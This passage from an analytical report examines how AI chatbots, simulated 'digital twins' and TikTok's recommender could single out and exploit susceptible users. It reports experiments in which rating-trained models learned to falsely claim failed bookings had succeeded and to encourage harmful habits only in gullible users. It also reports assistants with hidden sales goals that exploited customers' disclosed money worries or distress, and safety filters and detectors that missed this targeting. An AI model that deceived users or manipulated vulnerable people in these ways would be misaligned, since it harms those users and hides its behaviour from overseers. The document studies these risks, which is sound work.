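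Pohl and colleagues also asked which of the three comments was most convincing. This is closer to what an exploiter would want from a twin, because it concerns which message works on a particular person. The correlation between each person's ranking and their simulation's was almost exactly zero for all six models. Some people ranked first the comment that others ranked last, but the models tended to favour the same comments whoever they were simulating.

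*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) reports only slight agreement between models and people on whether an argument is persuasive. The models gave less weight to emotional appeals than people did, and more to signs of credibility. An exploiter who relied on the models would probably choose messages less emotional than the ones the target would respond to.

The most encouraging correlations for an exploiter come from *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), in which 1,035 people asked an AI for everyday advice. In some conversations, the AI had a hidden aim. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Four models, including the one that had given the advice, then used each conversation and the first rating to predict the second. The predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. Adding demographic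 facts and personality scores helped one model slightly and made little difference to the others.

The models made these predictions after seeing everything the person had said in reply, which an exploiter planning a message would not have. The participants also discussed different questions with assistants that had different aims, so part of the correlation may reflect which conversations move people in general. The predictions were still poor in absolute terms, with a typical error of at least 20 points, while the real changes had a standard deviation of about 22.

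### Simulated customers who keep listening

A sales study shows that a simulation can be wrong mainly about the people an exploiter fails to persuade. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) examined 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service; 793 of the conversations ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, Chen gave a language model the exchange so far and a profile of the customer, and had it write the customer's next message. Another model classified the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying.

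The simulation was accurate on average for customers who went on to buy, but it made non-buyers too eager. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages, compared with 13.5% for their simulated versions. They weighed up the purchase in 21.9% of messages, compared with 40.1% for the simulated versions.

Telling the model that it could be bored, impatient or uninterested reduced the average error to about a fifth. However, the error fell because the simulated buyers became too reluctant, and simulated buyers and non-buyers remained about as hard to tell apart as before. Although the model could act like a reluctant customer, it could not identify which customers were reluctant from the profile and the conversation so far.

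This would mislead anyone who used the simulation to choose a sales tactic. After a sales pitch, simulated customers considered the offer 75% of the time and real ones 45%. A program that learned from the simulation would pitch too often and get little practice with people who are about to leave. Other simulated people also seem too easily swayed. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) compared 341 people with simulated twins built from their demographic and personality data, and found that the twins moved more readily towards other people's opinions.

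### Why a search may find the twin's flaws

The errors described so far matter more when an exploiter searches for the best message instead of testing one. Suppose the twin's prediction for each message is the message's true effect on the person plus an unrelated error, and that across messages the predictions correlate at 0.2 with the true effects. The true effects then account for 0.2², or 4%, of the variance in the predictions. When the exploiter picks the message with the highest prediction, on average only 4% of its predicted advantage over a typical message is real.

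If the true effects have a standard deviation of 4 points, the message that scores highest among 1,000 in the simulation would look about 65 points better than a typical message but would really be 2.6 points better. The message that was really the most effective would be about 13 points better. Trying a million messages would raise the real gain only from 2.6 to 3.9 points. These figures assume a correlation of 0.2, which may be optimistic, because the rankings in Pohl and colleagues' study had a correlation of about zero.

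Some of that gain would also not be specific to the target. Because much the same arguments do best whoever a model is simulating, the top-scoring message would often be one that works on people in general. An exploiter could find such messages more reliably by testing them on other people.

The calculation assumes that errors are equally large for all messages. In practice, a search would drift towards unusual messages, where the twin is least reliable, so the extrapolation error that Dezfouli and colleagues warned of would make things worse. Their networks had at least learned from hundreds of people playing the same game, but a twin built from an interview has no such record of how people respond to the exploit.

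A search run on a twin can also discard exploits that would have worked on the person. If the twin always knows the number of African countries, an anchor won't move its answer, and anchoring will look useless even though it influences most people. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's o3 persuaded human participants in ways that had failed on a bot programmed to respond rationally. The people were playing assigned roles, and they may simply have been more cooperative than the bot. Still, an exploiter who had practised only on the bot would have given up on an approach that worked on people.

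### Benchmarks with invented listeners

Researchers often compare persuasive models using simulated listeners who do not correspond to any real person. *A Thousand Faces* (Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) uses 1,000 invented characters, each with a life history that explains why they hold a mistaken view and what might change their mind. For example, two people may both find camping exhausting, one because the tent leaked and the other because they had to organise everything, so a better tent would answer only the first person's objection.

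Zhuang and colleagues had a DeepSeek model try to persuade these characters with three methods. Three models, including DeepSeek, took turns playing the characters and judging whether they had changed their minds. The most successful method estimated the listener's position as the conversation went on and adjusted its arguments.

| Model playing the listener and judging | Simple method | Best method |
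|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 19.5% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 25.2% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3.6 | 4.9% | 10.0% |

The best method was the same for all three models, so a benchmark like this may be useful for comparing methods. The success rates are weak evidence about people, since they vary about fivefold depending on the listener and judge. On three older benchmarks, the same methods succeeded between 65% and 100% of the time. Human readers found the new characters' reasons easier to identify than those in one of the older benchmarks, but a believable character doesn't necessarily change its mind as a real person would.

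### What a twin can replace

At present, a twin can replace some of the questions an exploiter would otherwise have to ask. With a detailed interview, it is possible to guess someone's political and social attitudes well, which could help the exploiter choose a topic or avoid an obvious mistake. Simulations may also help the exploiter rank messages by average effect before trying them on strangers. The exploiter cannot learn from either use which message will work better on the target than on other people.

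None of the tests of opinion change gave the simulation anything like a two-hour interview, so they leave room for improvement. A convincing experiment would build twins from interviews of that length and have each twin choose a message from a large set. The researchers would then randomly assign each participant to receive their own twin's choice, the choice of someone else's twin, or the message that had worked best on average in an earlier trial. If people responded most strongly to their own twin's choice, the twins would have captured something about them that population data had missed. The result would be stronger if the twins also beat a regression trained on other people's responses to the same messages, because otherwise an exploiter with those responses would not need a twin.

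## Training experiments: systems that learn to single out susceptible users

To build a digital twin, an exploiter starts with one person and tries to predict what would work on them. An exploiter can also start with many people and learn which of them a particular kind of reply works on. A model can learn this without anyone intending it when companies train chatbots on user ratings. If some users reward replies that others would dislike, training a model to earn good ratings will favour treating the two groups differently.

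### Training a chatbot on its users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with prior safety training. In each round, the model talked to many users played by another language model, which also rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers trained the model towards the best-rated sixteenth of conversations, which they treated as having a thumbs-up, and away from the worst-rated sixteenth, which they treated as having a thumbs-down. They then began the next round with the updated model.

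In one setting, users asked the model to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always failed. Users could not see the error and gave poor ratings when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to say the booking had gone through. This lie is close to a universal exploit, because nobody who sees only the chat can tell it is false.

In another setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful habit such as gambling or drug use. When every user rated encouragement highly, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage the habit. But many real people would rather hear a difficult truth from a therapist, so the researchers then made only some of the users "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement.

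The model received a short description of each user's age, occupation, problem, history and character. The descriptions implied that gameable users were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, and that other users were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

### Why the average rating favours targeting

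Some invented ratings show why this happens.

| Reply | Rating from a susceptible user | Rating from any other user |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages the habit | 9 | 2 |
| Gives responsible advice | 5 | 8 |

If 2% of users are susceptible, a model that always gives responsible advice scores an average of 7.94, and one that always encourages the habit scores 2.14. A model that encourages only the susceptible users scores 8.02, the highest possible average. To reach it, the model has to base its replies on something that distinguishes the two groups, and the descriptions contain that information.

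The gain over always giving responsible advice is only 0.08 points, but the training method could still detect it because it selects individual conversations, and a harmful reply that earns a 9 would rank near the top. If the researchers ranked all users together, the susceptible 2% could account for up to about a third of the top-rated sixteenth of conversations.

Although the weakness is rare, the model uses data from many users to learn the rule linking it to a description, and can then apply the rule to a stranger without testing them. Williams and colleagues never showed the model the same description twice, so every user was new to it. The training data served as population data, and the model needed only a profile to choose its target. The theory of rare weaknesses discussed earlier allows for this when susceptible people share a known sign, but here the model learned the sign itself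 during training.

The sign that marks a user as susceptible can also be arbitrary. In a follow-up experiment, half the users were gameable, and the only sign of this was that their favourite colour was red rather than blue. The model learned to target them faster than when the descriptions suggested gullibility, perhaps because calling someone gullible made it more careful with them.

### How reliable the sign has to be

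With the invented ratings, encouraging a habit gains 4 points if the user is susceptible and loses 6 if not. If q is the chance that a user with a given description is susceptible, encouragement pays on average when

4q > 6(1 − q)

or when q is above 60%. For a sign to raise the chance from 2% to 60%, it must be more than 70 times as common among susceptible users as among others. The sign in the earlier example, which 90% of susceptible people and 5% of others showed, is only 18 times as common and would not be enough.

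The descriptions in the experiment could easily meet this standard, because a language model had written them to mark who was gameable. Traits measured in real people are much less informative. In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, people with lower self-esteem were significantly more likely to move to a harmful financial choice, but the links with unemployment and trust in AI were not significant. The trial also excluded people at particular risk, who might have shown stronger links.

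A weaker sign would be enough for milder manipulation. If ordinary users rated the harmful reply only half a point below the responsible one, a sign about six times as common among susceptible users as among ordinary ones would make targeting worthwhile. Training on ratings may therefore be more likely to produce selective flattery than selective encouragement of drug use.

A model can also learn about a user during the conversation. Williams and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which all users began with identical information, so the model could tell them apart only by their later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users. This shows that the model could sometimes rely on interaction data without being given a description of the user's weakness.

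However, half of the users in that version were gameable. If only 2% were gameable and the error rates stayed the same, about 7% of the users the model targeted would be gameable, and on the invented ratings it would do better to target nobody. Williams and colleagues expect the error rates to depend on how many users are gameable. Simulated users may also reveal their type more readily than real people. The model was also only recognising a kind of user from its training, which is easier than discovering a weakness that no earlier user had.

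### Safeguards that partly worked or backfired

The researchers first tried adding ordinary safety data to each round of training. Even when safety data made up 75% of the mix, it did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests could have concluded that the problem was solved.

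The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried worked reliably. In the therapy setting, the filter removed most clearly harmful examples, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the remaining borderline ones. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking. For example, it might ask whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often missed this, even though its instructions explained that users could not see the error and that hiding it was deceptive.

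Standard tests are particularly bad at detecting targeting because they contain few of the signs that trigger it. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model's scores were no different from the original model's. Reading a random sample of real conversations would be only somewhat better, since at that rate a sample of 100 would have a 13% chance of including no susceptible user. A more direct check is to compare replies to two users who differ in only one respect.

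The experiment does not show how often this would happen outside a simulation. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small model. But all these models are small by today's standards, and the ratings came from a language model following the researchers' instructions. Williams and colleagues did not use real users because of cost and ethical problems.

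### Assistants with a hidden sales goal

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) made such paired comparisons on a large scale in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*. They studied what happens when a company secretly instructs its customer assistant to promote an option. Unlike Williams and colleagues, they did not train the models to behave differently, so any targeting came from the instruction and what the models had already learned.

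The researchers wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options each, such as whether to take a $150 airline voucher or a $420 refund. For each model, they kept only the decisions on which it clearly preferred one option, and made the other option the company's goal. They then sent the model pairs of customer messages that differed in one sentence. In one pair, one customer wrote that money was extremely tight and the other that money was not an issue. Other pairs varied how distressed the customer was, how much they knew about the subject, or whether they had someone to ask.

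The researchers collected 619,600 replies from 15 models. Two language models judged whether each reply promoted the goal and whether it used the customer's disclosures to argue for that goal or to pressure the customer into it. In the voucher example, one assistant cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher, which was worth $270 less than the refund.

Some assistants push every customer, and some mention a customer's circumstances even without a hidden goal. To separate targeting from both habits, Jiang and colleagues used a *difference-in-differences*:

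targeting effect = (V with goal − V without goal) − (C with goal − C without goal)

Here V is the share of replies that exploit the disclosed vulnerability, and C is the share that exploit the opposite statement. Suppose the hidden goal raises V from 3% to 20% and C from 2% to 9%. The targeting effect is the difference between the two increases, 17 − 7 = 10 percentage points.

The table gives the results for the nine open models, in percentage points. The "hidden" instruction told the assistant to conceal its goal and sound neutral. The "scored" instruction offered it points for success and told it to consider what the customer believed, wanted and feared.

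| What the customer disclosed | Plain instruction (95% confidence interval) | Hidden instruction | Scored instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | +6.7 (5.2 to 8.2) | +0.4 | +11.6 |
| Financial strain | +10.4 (8.3 to 12.4) | +10.2 | +15.8 |
| Low knowledge | −3.4 (−4.5 to −2.3) | −0.7 | −8.4 |
| No one to ask | 0.0 (−1.0 to 1.0) | −2.0 | −0.4 |

The negative figures for low knowledge mean that the goal made assistants exploit customers' claims of knowledge more than their admissions of ignorance. People who say they know a subject may therefore give an assistant more to exploit than people who say they do not.

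The effects also depended on the company's goal. Distress had a larger effect when the goal was a more expensive or faster option (14.5 points) than when it was to skip a precaution (1.7). Financial strain showed the opposite pattern, with an effect of 12.7 points for skipping a precaution and 5.7 for a more expensive or faster option. The models may produce arguments that fit both the disclosure and the goal, since lack of money is an easy reason to give for skipping an inspection.

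The models also tended to use the same arguments. In about three-quarters of the sentences that exploited financial strain, they presented the cost as a saving or an investment. In about 70% of those that exploited distress, they offered emotional relief. The models seem to have learned stock responses to common problems, and they used the customer's sentence to choose between them. This is an easy way to single someone out, but it gives little reason to think a model could identify a weakness peculiar to one person.

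A hidden goal does not always produce this behaviour, but newer models are not all safer. GPT-6.1-sol, the newest GPT model tested, promoted the goal in at most 2.1% of replies under any instruction. The newest Gemini model did so in 88% of replies under the plain instruction, and its targeting effects were 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 for financial strain.

### Detecting the targeting

Jiang and colleagues also trained detectors to distinguish replies that exploited a disclosure from ordinary sales talk. The best detectors were right 79% of the time when given only the reply and 83% when also given the customer's message, compared with 50% for guessing. General-purpose language models not trained for the task scored at most 62%.

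These tests contained equal numbers of the two kinds of reply, which makes detection look easier than it would be in practice. When only 9% of replies exploited a disclosure, the better detectors found about two-thirds of the exploitative replies, and about a third of their warnings were false. These detectors could still help an auditor decide which conversations to read.

Detectors also did worse on kinds of vulnerability that were missing from their training data. Each test paired an exploitative reply with an ordinary sales reply. Detectors trained on three of the disclosures and tested on the fourth ranked 73% of pairs correctly, compared with 84% for detectors trained on the same number of replies covering all four. A detector trained on common weaknesses may therefore be of little help to someone with an unusual one.

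Detecting whether a company had set a goal was even harder. Detectors trained on replies from openly instructed assistants scored 53%, little better than chance, on GPT and Gemini models that had been told to hide the goal. Including hidden goals in the training data raised the score to 84%.

### From targeted replies to changed behaviour

Neither Williams and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues tested whether targeted replies changed what a real person did. In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, assistants with hidden goals influenced people's hypothetical choices. In emotional dilemmas, people moved to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with such an assistant and 12.8% with a neutral one. But the trial did not isolate the effect of mentioning a person's weakness. Jiang and colleagues cite a finding by Akbulut and colleagues that how often a model tries to manipulate does not reliably predict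 how well it succeeds. Tailoring also produced only small gains in the persuasion trials. An assistant that mentions a customer's money worries may therefore sell no more than one that simply recommends the product.

Simulated customers cannot settle this, for the reasons given earlier, even if researchers give them specific vulnerabilities, as in the *CogManip* (2026) benchmark of 1,000 manipulation scenarios. Researchers could measure the effect by giving real participants the same low-stakes recommendation with and without a reference to something they had disclosed.

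### Ratings from real users

Some companies have trained models on feedback from real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies from Meta's chatbot would receive a heart-shaped "Love" reaction. They then trained the chatbot using these predictions, along with scores for helpfulness and safety. In a test with randomly assigned users, the most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts than the original. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

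This version also said "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.7%, and sometimes ended conversations for no reason. In the training data, messages containing "bye" had been about twice as likely as others to receive a heart, probably because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. The chatbot had learned a tactic that worked on users in general. Han and colleagues did not test whether it had also learned to treat particular kinds of users differently. Only about one message in 1,000 received a heart, so a company would need many conversations to learn a rule about a small minority.

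OpenAI had a similar problem with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it began to withdraw within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had started to validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and thinks these probably contributed, along with other changes. Trials with a small number of users had looked good. OpenAI describes a general change in behaviour and does not say whether the model behaved worse with susceptible people, but it found that the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse. This memory could give a model the kind of personal description that Williams and colleagues wrote into their prompts.

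Real users do disclose vulnerabilities. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as several serious crises at once. The researchers also studied a separate set of conversations that users had rated. Those in which the replies posed a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs or taking over their personal decisions received a thumbs-up more often than average.

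The ratings also depended on whether users noticed the harm. Conversations in which people seemed to have adopted false beliefs had above-average ratings. Ratings were much lower when people had acted on the AI's advice against their own values, which they often regretted. Training on immediate ratings would therefore discourage harms that people recognise at once, and could encourage harms that they don't recognise at once.

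These are only correlations, since nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. They also don't show that training would make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's preference models, which score replies during training, to score possible replies to 360 invented conversations. Choosing the highest-scoring replies did not substantially raise or lower the share that were harmful in this way.

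A company could check for targeting without exposing anyone to harm. It could send the same messages, with different user memories attached, to versions of a model from before and after training on user ratings, and check whether training widened the gap between replies to vulnerable users and replies to others. This would detect targeting based on any characteristic the testers thought to vary, but the favourite-colour experiment suggests that the model might rely on one they would never think of.

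## Observing deployed recommenders

Recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media, have been learning from real users for years, whereas the chatbots in the training experiments learned mostly from invented ones. TikTok has more than a billion monthly users, and its main screen, the "For You" feed, shows each of them a different sequence of short videos. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, point out that new users don't have to choose friends or follow anyone first, because TikTok starts to infer their interests from signals such as how long they watch each video.

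A feed of this kind is a closed-loop system that may respond to one person hundreds of times a day. Its operators train it to increase *engagement*, which means watching, liking, sharing and similar behavior that the company can record. Exploiting some weaknesses increases engagement, so the feed can learn to exploit them even if its operators aren't looking for them.

### How a feed chooses the next video

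Large recommenders generally work in four steps. A fast, rough search first narrows millions of videos to a few hundred candidates, such as videos that people with a similar history have finished. To rank these candidates, a slower model predicts how likely the user is to watch each one to the end, like it or share it, and combines the predictions into one score per video. The system mostly shows videos with high scores but adds some whose scores are uncertain, because it can't learn whether someone enjoys chess videos without showing them some. Engineers call this *exploration*. Finally, the system records what the user did and updates its predictions.

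Users send explicit signals when they like a video or mark it "Not Interested", and implicit signals when they watch to the end or swipe away. TikTok encourages people to rely on implicit signals. It advises anyone who wants a better feed to "simply use and enjoy the app" (quoted by Kaplan and colleagues).

### Placing one person among many

A simple version of the ranking step is the *factor model*, a method that engineers have long used to predict film ratings:

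predicted response = averages + person vector · item vector

The averages are how much of a video people watch in general, how much of this video people watch, and how much of any video this person watches. A vector here is a list of numbers, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results.

Suppose, for example, that each vector has two numbers, the response is the percentage of a video that someone watches, and the averages are 50% for every video.

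| Video | Item vector |
|---|---|
| Football clip | (10, 0) |
| Sad song | (0, 10) |
| Monologue about loneliness | (−5, 15) |

A program sets these numbers. It starts with random ones for every person and video, then adjusts them until the formula fits millions of recorded viewings. Videos that the same people finish end up with similar vectors. The monologue has a high second number because people who finish sad songs usually finish it too, and a negative first number because football viewers tend to skip it. The model doesn't label the second number as sadness, though an engineer might notice that it tends to be higher for sad videos.

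Now suppose a new user watches 40% of the football clip and 70% of the sad song. If their vector is (x, y), then 50 + 10x = 40 and 50 + 10y = 70, so the vector is (−1, 2). The predicted watch percentage for the monologue is 50 + (−1)(−5) + 2·15, or 85%. The feed would rank a video about loneliness near the top, although this user has never seen one. The system calculated the user's vector from two of their own responses, using item vectors it had learned from everyone's behaviour.

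Two responses would not be enough in practice, because people also stop watching for unrelated reasons, such as the doorbell ringing. Suppose the second number varies between people with a standard deviation of 1, and each viewing has noise with a standard deviation of 30 points. By the weighting formula given earlier, the user's own responses would get half the weight after nine sad songs and 80% after 36. This is faster than in the advertising example, and the measurement is more useful because it improves the prediction for every video with a large second number. Real systems use many more numbers and so need more responses, but people watching short videos produce them quickly.

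If other people share a weakness that affects what they watch, it will appear as a pattern in the item vectors learned from their viewing records. The recommender can then place a new user near those people after a few dozen responses. A weakness that nobody else has leaves no such pattern, though a feed might still happen to show that person a video they can't stop watching and follow it with others by the same creator.

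The model also does not distinguish weaknesses from tastes. Someone who loves melancholy music and someone who is becoming depressed could have the same vector.

### Features that work on nearly everyone

Some parts of a feed do not depend on the person vector. With *infinite scroll* the page never ends, *autoplay* starts the next video without a tap, and notifications prompt people to return to the app. A company can design these once and give them to every user.

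In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) names infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender. The Commission argues that constant new content puts people into "autopilot mode", and that TikTok failed to assess the resulting harm and disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also considers TikTok's time-management tools too easy to dismiss and says its parental controls require too much time and skill from parents. It wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender.

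TikTok called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of its platform and promised to challenge them by every available means, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

One of TikTok's own experiments supports the complaint about its tools. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) describes internal material that Kentucky's attorney general quoted in a lawsuit without properly redacting it. TikTok had tested a prompt that appeared by default after 60 minutes of use in a day. Teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107. According to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, the lawsuit alleges that TikTok planned to revisit the design if the prompt reduced teenagers' use by more than 10%.

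Even if a few teenagers cut their use a lot, most evidently kept scrolling. Still, the app holds some users more strongly than others. In a 2019 document quoted by Allyn and colleagues, TikTok noted that younger users scored higher on most measures of engagement. Age therefore predicts how strongly the app will affect a user, but not which videos will have that effect.

### Content learned for one user

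The second finding concerns what the feed learns about each person. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, the European Commission objects that someone who interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image receives more and more of them. The Commission calls these sequences "rabbit holes" and considers them especially harmful to minors and vulnerable adults. The two cases partly overlap, since the February finding also names the recommender, but officials said the November case was about recommendations, not notifications or endless scrolling.

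In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, Martin (2026) reports what officials told journalists about the evidence. Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as videos of people showing what they eat in a day. Officials said such videos can seem harmless one at a time but do damage through repetition. If this is an exploit, it lies in the sequence of videos.

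The Commission also thinks TikTok's safeguards do not work. Officials said the company's methods for varying the feed are ineffective, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and "Not Interested" stops working after a while. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, one reason is that the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's stated wish to see less of something. The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on explicit preferences, make its controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly.

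TikTok calls the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate". According to *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026), the company still had to respond formally in mid-November. Both findings are preliminary. If the Commission confirms either, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Officials keep their test methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking how quickly the Commission's test feeds narrowed, or for how many kinds of user.

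### Audits with scripted accounts

Independent researchers can use scripted accounts to measure how quickly a feed specialises. Kaplan and colleagues ran the TikTok app on simulated phones. For each of three topics, an account searched for it and watched the first 25 results. The account then went through 200 videos in the For You feed, watching every video on the topic and skipping the rest within two seconds. Another account skipped everything.

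Kaplan and colleagues also found a way to copy an account. They replayed its viewing records to TikTok's servers to give new accounts the same history, which nobody can do with a person. For the next 200 videos, some copies skipped everything, while others watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not Interested". Half of each group then went back to watching videos on the topic without marking them. They counted it as a relapse if such an account then received significantly more videos on the topic than a copy that had not changed its behaviour.

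| Topic | Share of feed, account that skipped everything | Share of feed, account that watched the topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 8.5% | 44.5% | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 1.5% | 38% | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 1.5% | 44.5% | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

A search and 25 videos, followed by consistent watching, were therefore enough to make about two-fifths of the next 200 videos about one topic. For sports betting, that is about 30 times the usual share. The search was not essential, since accounts that watched the cooking videos in their feed without searching were also eventually shown many more of them than new accounts were.

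One result seems to contradict the Commission. In a separate test, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching cooking videos, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that watched them and then marked them "Not Interested". In the last group, explicit refusal outweighed viewing time. But these accounts refused every cooking video they saw, and the button is in a menu that many users may never find. A person who presses it occasionally and keeps watching in between may get the result that the Commission describes. A third of the accounts that had refused a topic for 200 videos received much more of it again once they resumed watching, which supports this reading.

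Amnesty International has run similar tests with more sensitive material. Dittmer, who works there, reports that some accounts set up as children's went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. At 8 to 30 seconds per video, an hour is 120 to 450 videos.

A scripted account behaves more consistently than any person. It watches every video it is shown on one topic, never gets bored or develops other interests, and has no moods that the videos could change. Audits can therefore show how a feed responds to a pattern of behaviour, but not how many people behave that way or what happens to them. Kaplan and colleagues say they do not expect real users to see the same degree of personalisation.

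### Histories donated by users

European data protection law lets people request their own records, and some give them to researchers. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) analysed histories from 347 TikTok users, covering 9.2 million video views. It counted a video as personalised if it was related to something the user had already shown an interest in, for example by sharing a hashtag with a video the user had recently liked. By this measure, between 30% and 50% of the first thousand videos were personalised.

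That range resembles the shares in the scripted audit, but Kaplan and colleagues counted a single topic, while a donor's personalised videos could cover football, baking and a dozen other subjects. Ordinary feeds probably narrow much less than the feeds of accounts used to watch only one topic.

Vombatkere and colleagues also found that liking and following influenced personalisation the most. The scripted accounts received specialised feeds without liking or following anything, so neither action is necessary for personalisation. Likes and follows may seem more important in the donated data partly because the method uses them to decide which videos count as personalised.

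Donated histories come from real people, but they don't show what the same person would have watched on a different feed. If the share of sad videos in someone's history rises over a month, the feed may have caused the rise, or the person's mood may have worsened first. The records are also incomplete, because about 800,000 of the 4.9 million videos had been deleted or made private before researchers could collect their details. These would include videos that TikTok removed for breaking its rules.

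Watching is also hard to interpret. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), for which users donated histories covering 170 to 450 days, treats the percentage of a video watched as a sign of interest. This is reasonable for studying tastes, but someone who wished they could look away could produce the same record.

### Documents disclosed in lawsuits

Companies have data that outsiders lack, and some of it has become public through lawsuits. In the Kentucky material, a TikTok employee describes following several accounts devoted to pain and sadness and reaching a "negative" filter bubble in 20 minutes, which would be roughly 40 to 150 videos. The employee also reported feeling sadder, despite having been in high spirits lately. According to another document, users end up in filter bubbles after 30 minutes of use in one sitting.

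The best-known number in the lawsuit is 260 videos, which is how many people watch before forming a habit, according to TikTok. Kentucky's lawyers converted this into "under 35 minutes" by assuming that each video lasts 8 seconds, which is about as short as they get. With 30-second videos, it would take more than two hours. The number also measures when people form a habit of using the app, not how specialised their feed has become.

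In late 2021, TikTok developed a change to its algorithm that interrupted long runs of videos on subjects such as loneliness and extreme dieting. It introduced the change in early 2022 but withheld it from about 10% of American users to measure the effect on engagement, according to a Bloomberg investigation described in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026). This group of about 15 million people included a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide that February, less than four weeks after TikTok randomly assigned him to it.

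TikTok later reviewed the videos he had seen. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) reports that he viewed more than 7,500 in his last two weeks, over 500 a day. Of these, 73% had themes of sadness or personal struggle, and 10% broke TikTok's rules on suicide and self-harm. *TikTok gave children placebo safety controls in undisclosed experiments, New York alleges* (Biometric Update) notes that these facts do not by themselves establish that TikTok caused his death.

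One person's history cannot show how a different feed would have affected him, but the experiment he was in could show the average effect across users. TikTok chose the 10% at random, so researchers could compare how long the two groups watched, how their viewing changed and, with medical records, how many came to harm. TikTok has not published such a comparison.

Biometric Update also describes three 2023 experiments with a button that was supposed to reset the feed. According to New York's attorney general, TikTok in more than 63,000 cases gave users a button that did nothing, and compared their time on the app and the advertising revenue with those of users whose button worked. The state alleges that even a working reset lasted only 200 videos. If so, TikTok was in effect testing how much a user's history adds to time on the app and advertising revenue over those 200 videos. TikTok denies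 the allegations and says it routinely tests features under real conditions.

Documents of this kind are selective because state lawyers chose the passages to support their case. TikTok says the Kentucky complaint uses misleading quotes and old documents taken out of context.

### Why engagement can rise while users are worse off

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan show that what people watch may not reflect what they want, even when a company wants only to please its users. In their model, a person has an impulsive side, which reacts to the next video, and a reflective side, which cares whether the time is well spent. The company sees only the person's behavior, which both sides influence.

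In a simplified version of the model, a session begins with worthwhile videos. After each one, there is a chance q that another worthwhile one follows. Otherwise the rest of the session is worthless. The reflective side would stop at that point, but before each further video there is a chance p that impulse carries the person on anyway. A worthwhile video has value v, and the time that any video takes could have been spent on something else worth c. On average,

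videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − c)/(1 − q) − c·p/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the worthwhile videos and the second covers the ones watched on impulse. The table uses v = 3 and c = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.50 | 11 | 19 |
| Better videos | 0.95 | 0.50 | 21 | 39 |
| Stronger pull | 0.90 | 0.92 | 21 | 9 |
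| Much stronger pull | 0.90 | 0.97 | 42 | −12 |

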